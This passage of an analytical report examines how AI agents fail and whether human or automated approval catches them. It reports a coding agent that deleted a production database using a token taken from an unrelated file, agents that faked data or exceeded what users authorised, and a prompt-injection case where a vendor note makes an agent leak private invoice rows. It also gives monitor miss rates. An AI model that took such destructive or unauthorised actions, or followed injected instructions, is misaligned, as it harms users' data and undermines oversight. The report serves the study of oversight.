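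| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning that the model wrote before the command, if the trace includes any |

Railway confirmed the deletion. The statement about the rules is less well supported, because the rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive "git commands", which alter a project's code and its history, and does not mention databases. The agent reasonably argued that deleting a database was far worse, but it extended the rule beyond its wording to support its apology. PocketOS also had its own rules, and Crane says the agent's description is consistent with them.

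The guess about staging would explain the failure, but it is the hardest part to confirm. Reasoning the model wrote before it ran the command would be better evidence than the apology, because the model didn't yet know the outcome. That reasoning wouldn't be conclusive, since models in Yang and colleagues' experiments often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave the false answer anyway. A stronger test would be to rerun the task many times in a safe copy of the system, with and without a clear statement that the volume also holds production data. If the agent deleted the volume just as often either way, the mistaken guess would probably not be the cause.

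The passage of the apology that Crane published also omits the token the agent took from an unrelated file, without which the deletion would have failed. An investigator relying only on the apology would tell the agent to verify more and might leave the token where it was. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt", since some of them came from the chatbot.

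### Why a few cases don't give a rate

These incidents show that agents can destroy live data, and roughly how, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it happens. They became public because someone with an audience posted about them, and because an agent's apology attracts press coverage. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, and the press doesn't report on agents that delete nothing.

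Even with a complete list of deletions, calculating how often agents delete data would require knowing how many times they had the chance to. Suppose agents wiped 100 live databases in a year. Over a million sessions with such databases, that would be one deletion per 10,000 sessions, which would alarm most companies. Over a billion sessions, it would be one per 10 million.

People and ordinary software also destroy data and cause outages. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets in 2024, and the fund would have lost everything it stored there if it had not kept a backup with another company. Two months before the Kiro incident, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Engadget's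 *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes that outage as more serious than the ones the newspaper attributed to AI.

Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro. This gives some support to Amazon's claim of coincidence. If most engineers use an AI tool every week, many outages will happen around the time someone was using one, whatever the cause. Showing that agents make outages more likely would require comparing similar changes made with and without them.

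Public incident databases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three linked reports, and the invented login policy from a year earlier as incident 1039. The gap of 430 includes incidents of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often agents delete data. An entry doesn't mean anyone has established the cause, and the PocketOS entry lists the agent only as "reportedly" running Claude Opus 4.6.

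The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from news reports and provides summaries labelled as AI-generated. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says that the incident led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had restored his database. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent deleted "all backups", which matches Crane's first post but not what Railway later found. A count of permanent losses based on these entries would be too high by at least one. A researcher who relied on them without checking the parties' statements would repeat the mistake of the engineer with the outdated wiki.

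Hosting companies can count these incidents better, because they see every deletion and every request to undo one. But Railway's system handled the PocketOS command the same way it would have handled one from a person or an ordinary script. Unless agents identify themselves, a provider may know from its records how often customers lose data but not how often an agent was responsible.

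## How the arrangement of agents affects errors, 2025–2026

Reports of deleted databases mostly describe one agent with too much access. When several agents share a task, errors also depend on their arrangement, meaning which agent receives which output and whether any agent can check that output against its source. In 2023 OWASP advised developers to divide complex tasks among agents, expecting this to reduce errors and make blame easier to assign. Experiments comparing arrangements have since found that adding agents improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

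### Five arrangements

Most systems use one of five arrangements or a mixture of them:

| Arrangement | Who sees whose output | Chances to catch an error | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent sees all its own earlier steps | Its own review, or a check outside it | One continuous record without handoffs |
| Fixed sequence | Each agent sees the previous agent's output | Every handoff, if the next agent also has the source | The same stages in the same order every time |
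| Independent agents | Only the part that combines the answers sees them all | The combining step, if it compares the answers | Separate records side by side |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator sees every worker's output, and workers see what it sends them | The orchestrator, or a checker that it calls | Handoffs through one point, in an order that may vary |
| Free discussion | Every agent sees the others' messages | Any reply | A conversation that repeats claims, often without their source |

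With a single agent, no information gets lost between agents, but no other agent checks the work. In a fixed sequence, an error passes from one agent to the next, as Xie and colleagues observed when they planted one at the start of a chain. Any later agent could stop the error, but only by looking for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents forecasting an event, in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

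Independent agents can't mislead one another, but their answers are useful as a check only if something compares them. A program that just joins their reports passes on every error in them.

A central orchestrator can detect conflicts between two workers' outputs, but its own mistakes can reach every worker. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a small orchestration flaw that makes agents keep handing over ambiguous subtasks until some agents fail and others accept hallucinated outputs as true.

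In a free discussion, an agent may hear the same false claim several times. If it has a 20% chance of accepting the claim from any one agent, its chance of accepting it after hearing it from three agents is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Xie and colleagues use a formula of this kind to explain why errors spread fast in closely connected groups. Discussion can also remove correct answers. In one of the forecasting cases, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and in another, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

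The arrangement of agents also affects which failures people can observe and attribute, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026). They add that earlier surveys had hardly explored this connection.

### Fourteen ways for a group of agents to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses traces to build a catalogue of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Human experts first read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, described what went wrong and grouped the descriptions into types. Several of them then labelled the same traces separately, and the team revised the definitions until the labels agreed, with a final Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent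 systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role instructions (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
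| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of the failures the model found, so they don't give the chance that a run will fail in a particular way.

Verification failures often involve a check that is too shallow. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the game followed the rules of chess. The checker in the invoice example would make the same kind of error if it approved €48,000 without looking at the invoice. MAST has no type for misreading a number, so it draws attention to the checker, whereas the definition of a decisive error identifies the agent that misread the number.

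Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the design of the system and would not disappear with a better model. They compare multi-agent systems to organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. To test this, they changed ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer role instructions raised its success on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A workflow that checked the program against the overall objective raised it from the same baseline to 40.6%.

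The experiment shows that design matters, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks, and a stronger model might have helped more. The category names also make the argument look stronger than it is. "System design" includes disobeying the task instructions, which the model could just as well have caused. An agent that acts against its own reasoning counts as misalignment between agents, although an agent working alone can do that too.

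MAST is also less useful for agents that belong to different companies. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of its failure types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures occur only between agents with separate owners and private information. Cemri and colleagues also left out some closed systems because they couldn't get traces.

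### What "17.2 times" measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared arrangements under more controlled conditions. The team from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

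Besides a single agent, they tested four arrangements:

- Three independent agents, with a final step that joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- An orchestrator that directed three workers for up to five rounds (centralised).
- Three agents that debated for three rounds (decentralised).
- An orchestrator whose workers could also exchange some messages directly (hybrid).

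They did not test a fixed sequence.

The study is best known for its figures on "error amplification", which were 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a central orchestrator. It is easy to read these as meaning that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as one agent. That can't be right, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so no arrangement could fail more than 1.9 times as often. The last column below divides each arrangement's average failure rate by the single agent's:

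| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | "Error amplification" | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1–1.3. They define the larger figures as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the amount of text in the traces. Even on that definition the figures are puzzling, because the highest is for independent agents, which never communicate and among which the study found no coordination failures.

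Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). They had calculated only one amplification value per arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks, so the figures can't show whether errors spread more in some tasks than in others.

Some later work has nevertheless treated 17.2 and 4.4 as failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites them alongside a model of why a central hub catches errors. In that model, *n* independent agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The limit for three agents is 3, so 17.2 must measure something else.

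The study's counts of factual errors are more informative. Arrangements with an orchestrator or a debate reduced the factual error rate by an average of 22.7%, while independent agents raised it by 4.6%. Most of the improvement came from keeping track of information. Agents left out earlier facts they needed in 15.8–25.2% of cases at baseline, but in 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with a debate. Numerical errors, which are closer to the misread invoice, fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3% in both arrangements. The hybrid arrangement raised them slightly, to 26.4%. It also had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the central orchestrator.

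### When several agents do better

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, an orchestrator with three workers solved 63.1% of the tasks and a single agent solved 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Even independent agents improved on the single agent by 57%. The workers could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, each with a separate context, while the single agent went through the sources one at a time and examined none of them in depth.

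In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before it, and the same arrangement cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The orchestrator assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third worker's task was necessary. Independent agents had the lowest success rate, at 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average relative effect of using several agents was −0.3%.

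Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the arrangements as having equal token budgets, but they also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the orchestrated system. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the orchestrated system seems to have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the improvement in financial analysis may therefore come from the extra tokens, which a company might still be happy to pay for.

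The best multi-agent arrangement also helped newer models on the web research tasks, raising success from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, but only from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2. The study's formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three.

Using several agents is especially promising when something other than a language model can judge their work. *WybeCoder* (2026) has agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and divides each proof into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving more computation to one group of these agents was better than starting a second copy of the group until the first had made about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, starting a second copy was better after about 22 calls.

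Kim, Gu and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent arrangement would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks, too few to measure small differences. The 45% figure also depends on a statistical interaction that was no longer significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

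Yang and Shi (2026) raise these problems in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* and add another. If a single agent gets lucky in a test, its score rises and the apparent gain from adding agents falls, so the two would be negatively related even if the extra agents had no effect.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, after publishing their plan in advance. An orchestrator spoke to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, this three-agent system did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. It scored 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted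 a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on tokens, the system at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

The extra agents did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the most important error here. This is less surprising because their instructions did not make them a check on the orchestrator. The policy advisor spoke only when the orchestrator asked it something, and the database agent had to carry out orders and could not veto them. Yang and Shi designed a version whose checker could veto an order or a message, but did not evaluate it in this study.

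Yang and Shi's study may also exaggerate how bad orchestration is. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change records were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised to fix such a problem and repeat the test, but they disclose that they tried the fix only on a small scale. In the tied comparison, changing the model that simulated the customer produced a 10-point advantage for using several agents. All six models playing the agents were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so stronger models might coordinate better.

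Other work suggests that a dedicated checker can help in this setting. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which verifiers that used the conversation with the customer improved the success of airline agents by 6–12 points, counting only tasks solved in all four attempts. They also cite Tran and Kiela, who compared a single agent with several agents given the same reasoning budget and found that the single agent did at least as well at every budget except the smallest.

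*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned the roles of several specialised agents into a library of skills for one agent. The single agent performed about as well and used far fewer tokens, but it became worse at choosing the right skill once the library grew past a certain size, especially if the skills were easy to confuse.

### Different models, the same mistakes

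Using a second model to check the first works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

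Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Some of the agreement between models' errors may be an artefact of the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. Even so, a second model can repeat the first one's mistake in practice, because a number that is easy to misread can mislead both. Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. For example,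 several models invented the same package names.

Shared errors make models less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues had some models judge others, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. In an agent system, a weak checker could therefore approve false figures and block true ones.

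*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem with forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors among human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1–0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with about 53% at a correlation of 0.2. However, 0.77 overstates how much the models share the same faults, because an unexpected event causes errors in everyone's forecasts. Even two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 60% chance would have identical errors.

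Shared errors weaken voting in the same way. Suppose three models each misread 2% of invoices. If their mistakes are independent, at least two models will be wrong on only about 0.1% of invoices. If half of each model's mistakes come from something in the document that misleads all three, such as a smudged decimal point, the figure rises to about 1%, so voting only halves the error rate.

Mixing models did not help much in the scaling study either. On the web research tasks, teams whose orchestrator and workers used different models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher. Most of these mixtures combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so they were a poor test of whether different kinds of model catch each other's mistakes.

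### The invoice in three arrangements

Three arrangements of agents could handle the €4,800 invoice. In a fixed sequence, the reader agent passes the amount to a script that checks its format, and the payment agent then pays. With independent readers, three agents read the invoice separately and a script pays the amount that at least two report. In the original arrangement, an orchestrator sends the reader agent's figure to a checker before it instructs the payment agent.

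Suppose again, for illustration, that each reader misreads 2% of invoices, and that half of these errors come from flaws in the document that would mislead every model in the same way. Suppose also that a checker with both the invoice and the extracted amount catches 80% of the other errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | Tracing a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 20 | Compare the invoice with the reader's output |
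| Three independent readers | About 10 | Compare the three readings, which may all agree |
| Orchestrator, checker gets only the amount | 20 | Follow every message, and find out what the orchestrator left out |
| Orchestrator, checker also gets the invoice | 12 | Follow every message, and find out how the checker used the invoice |

The two versions of the orchestrator differ only in whether the checker receives the invoice, and that difference accounts for eight wrong payments. The arrangement matters mainly because it determines which agents get the evidence. None of these systems can catch an error caused by a flaw in the invoice itself. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order could catch many of these errors in any of the arrangements, including the fixed sequence, which would then be both cheap and fairly safe.

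Errors are easiest to trace when the agents run in a fixed sequence. Programmers chose the order of the steps, so an engineer knows where to look, and only the reader agent produces a number from the document. Rerunning the system repeats the same steps, even if the reader agent gives a different answer.

When three agents read the same payment amount and the majority decides, the trace shows any disagreement and which agent reported a different amount. If all three wrongly report €48,000, there is no disagreement to notice. A decisive error is usually defined as the earliest error whose correction alone would have prevented the failure, and here no error qualifies, because correcting one agent would still leave two votes for €48,000. If only two agents were wrong, correcting either would break the false majority. The definition would then select whichever of the two acted first, a choice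 based more on timing than on cause.

An orchestrator adds places where the amount could change. It might copy the figure incorrectly, summarise the invoice badly or send the checker a different document. A complete trace would reveal the error, but someone has to read it, and orchestrated systems produce much more to read, averaging 27.7 turns per task in the scaling study, nearly four times as many as a single agent. A language model acting as the orchestrator may also choose a different route in the next run, which makes the failure harder to reproduce.

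### Whether dividing a task makes blame clearer

Handoffs between agents make an error easier to locate, whereas a single agent that reads an invoice, checks it and pays it might not write down the amount it extracted until it makes the payment. Blame can be harder to assign, because many failures lie in how the agents interact. In one of the MAST examples, an agent that worked with a phone app had the correct format for a username but didn't pass it to its supervising agent. The supervising agent didn't request it, and the login kept failing. Correcting either agent could have solved the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. For example, testing the reading, checking and payment agents separately would not reveal that the checking agent never receives the invoice.

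Yang and Shi's experiment had a real failure of this kind, in which the database agent made changes that didn't match the orchestrator's orders. The underlying fault was the researchers' decision not to show the orchestrator the tool descriptions, so it wrote orders without information about what the tools required. The database agent may have been repairing those orders, but an engineer who compared an order with the mismatched change would naturally blame the agent for disobeying. Yang and Shi could identify the fault because they had built the system and recorded both the orders and the actions. A customer who saw only the wrong database entry could not have traced it to the missing tool descriptions.

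Dividing work among agents can therefore cause failures itself, so OWASP was only partly right to expect it to make blame clearer. In a fixed sequence, whoever wrote the sequence is responsible for it. When a model decides during the run which agent gets which document, no person has chosen to withhold the invoice from the checker. The company could still ask why its developers left that choice to a model, but the trace alone wouldn't show the reason.

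## Whether approval catches agents' errors, 2025–2026

An agent that checks another agent's work may lack the original document or make the same mistake. Many developers therefore have a person approve actions at checkpoints, and official guidance now recommends this.

One reason to involve a person is that people know things nobody told the system, for instance that a supplier has never charged more than €6,000. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users most often interrupted the coding agent Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). A person can also stop an irreversible action. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so a review afterwards would have come too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that tests before release can't cover everything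 a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. Finally, a person can answer for a decision afterwards, which a model can't.

All of this depends on the person reading the request and having enough information to recognise a bad one.

### Too many requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be perfectly sensible, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do push back on some kinds of request. (Many of those rejections may be matters of preference rather than errors that the user spotted.)

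Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came in time.

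Other users keep the prompts but don't read them carefully. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a test of a permission system, three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

OWASP warned about overwhelmed reviewers in early 2025, and Anthropic later measured how often reviewers miss a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to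 lose than a developer with a live database, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Even if real developers rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

Psychologists measured automation bias long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the critical events, while those with it responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid missed them. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges contradicted the advice.

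People may also get worse at catching agents' errors over time. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues revive this argument, but theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and the evidence that AI use erodes people's skills is still early.

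### Requests without their history

A permission prompt usually shows only the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

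Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
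| The details, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Measuring it requires both approval columns, because a reviewer who refused every request would never approve a harmful one but would also block all the harmless ones.

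Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on links across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the reorganised version. Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had reason to be suspicious because half the requests were harmful.

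*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems in 290 reports about agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

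A clerk asked to confirm a €48,000 payment that the checker agent has approved would have the same difficulty without the invoice.

### Work that looks right

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have all the material and plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. In one of these, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

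Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In only 35 cases did a participant's targeted tests or questions produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. Testing a charge with an equal refund, for example, would have shown a nonzero balance.

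Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. A visible failure also made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

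A description of the agent's process can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

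In the second study, people judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which doesn't rule out errors such as a misread number.

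The third study tested an improved interface with lists of requirements and assumptions linked to the trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it with the improved interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed, because the interface ticked off a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it hadn't.

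These results fit earlier research, cited by Hossain and colleagues, which found that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make an answer easier to verify. Their own interface took its facts from recorded tool calls, not from the agent's account of its work.

The studies also weaken the argument that approving an agent's action makes a person responsible for it. Someone who clicks "approve" has formally accepted the action, but Dissanayake and colleagues argue that final approval alone doesn't establish meaningful responsibility, because people often lack the understanding needed to exercise it. Requiring a clerk's approval could let a company blame the clerk for wrong payments without protecting the company any better against them.

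### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a program, usually with a language model inside it, that examines an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. It allows routine ones, blocks risky ones and passes a few to the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes roughly this process:

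1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. A model quickly judges each remaining action and flags it if in doubt.
3. The model reasons at greater length about the flagged actions and clears most of them.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

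OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and Auto-review examines only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

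Both companies have published error rates, though the tests differ too much to rank the products:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick judgement only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, quick judgement and longer reasoning | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026, commands shown to the testers | 11% | – |
| OpenAI | 9.7% | 0.9% |

In the first two rows, longer reasoning prevents about 95% of wrongful blocks but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

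OpenAI's 9.7% figure is for synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. Its 0.9% figure is the share of requests that the reviewer denied in a sample users had approved. User approval is weak evidence that a request was legitimate, because users who click through prompts also approve harmful actions, so some of the denials may have been correct.

### Whether overreliance moves to another model

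Replacing a reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands with one that catches 89% reduces overreliance, because the checking is closer to what the possible harm warrants. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

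But the user now depends on the reviewer's judgement as well as the agent's, and both are language models, which tend to share errors. The experiment with 1,053 testers also shows that a distracted person adds little to auto mode's review. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands that auto mode misses are apparently harder for people to spot too, at least when they are clicking through prompts.

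A larger gap is that auto mode's reviewer may be unable to tell whether a value came from a tool or the agent made it up, as Anthropic acknowledges. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Leaving out the explanations is sensible because it stops the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something. Leaving out the results makes factual errors harder to catch. If the company has told its agents to pay approved invoices, a payment of €48,000 looks authorised, and a reviewer like this has no invoice to compare it with. Such a reviewer can reduce overreliance on an agent's sense of what it is allowed to do, but it doesn't reduce reliance on the agent's facts.

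A reviewer that tracks where data came from could close part of this gap. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which sources, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of test runs with a harmful result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Such a monitor would show that the payment amount came from the reader agent's output, but somebody would still have to require a comparison with the invoice.

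Both companies advise against treating their reviewers as complete protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was ambiguous.

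### Which actions need a person

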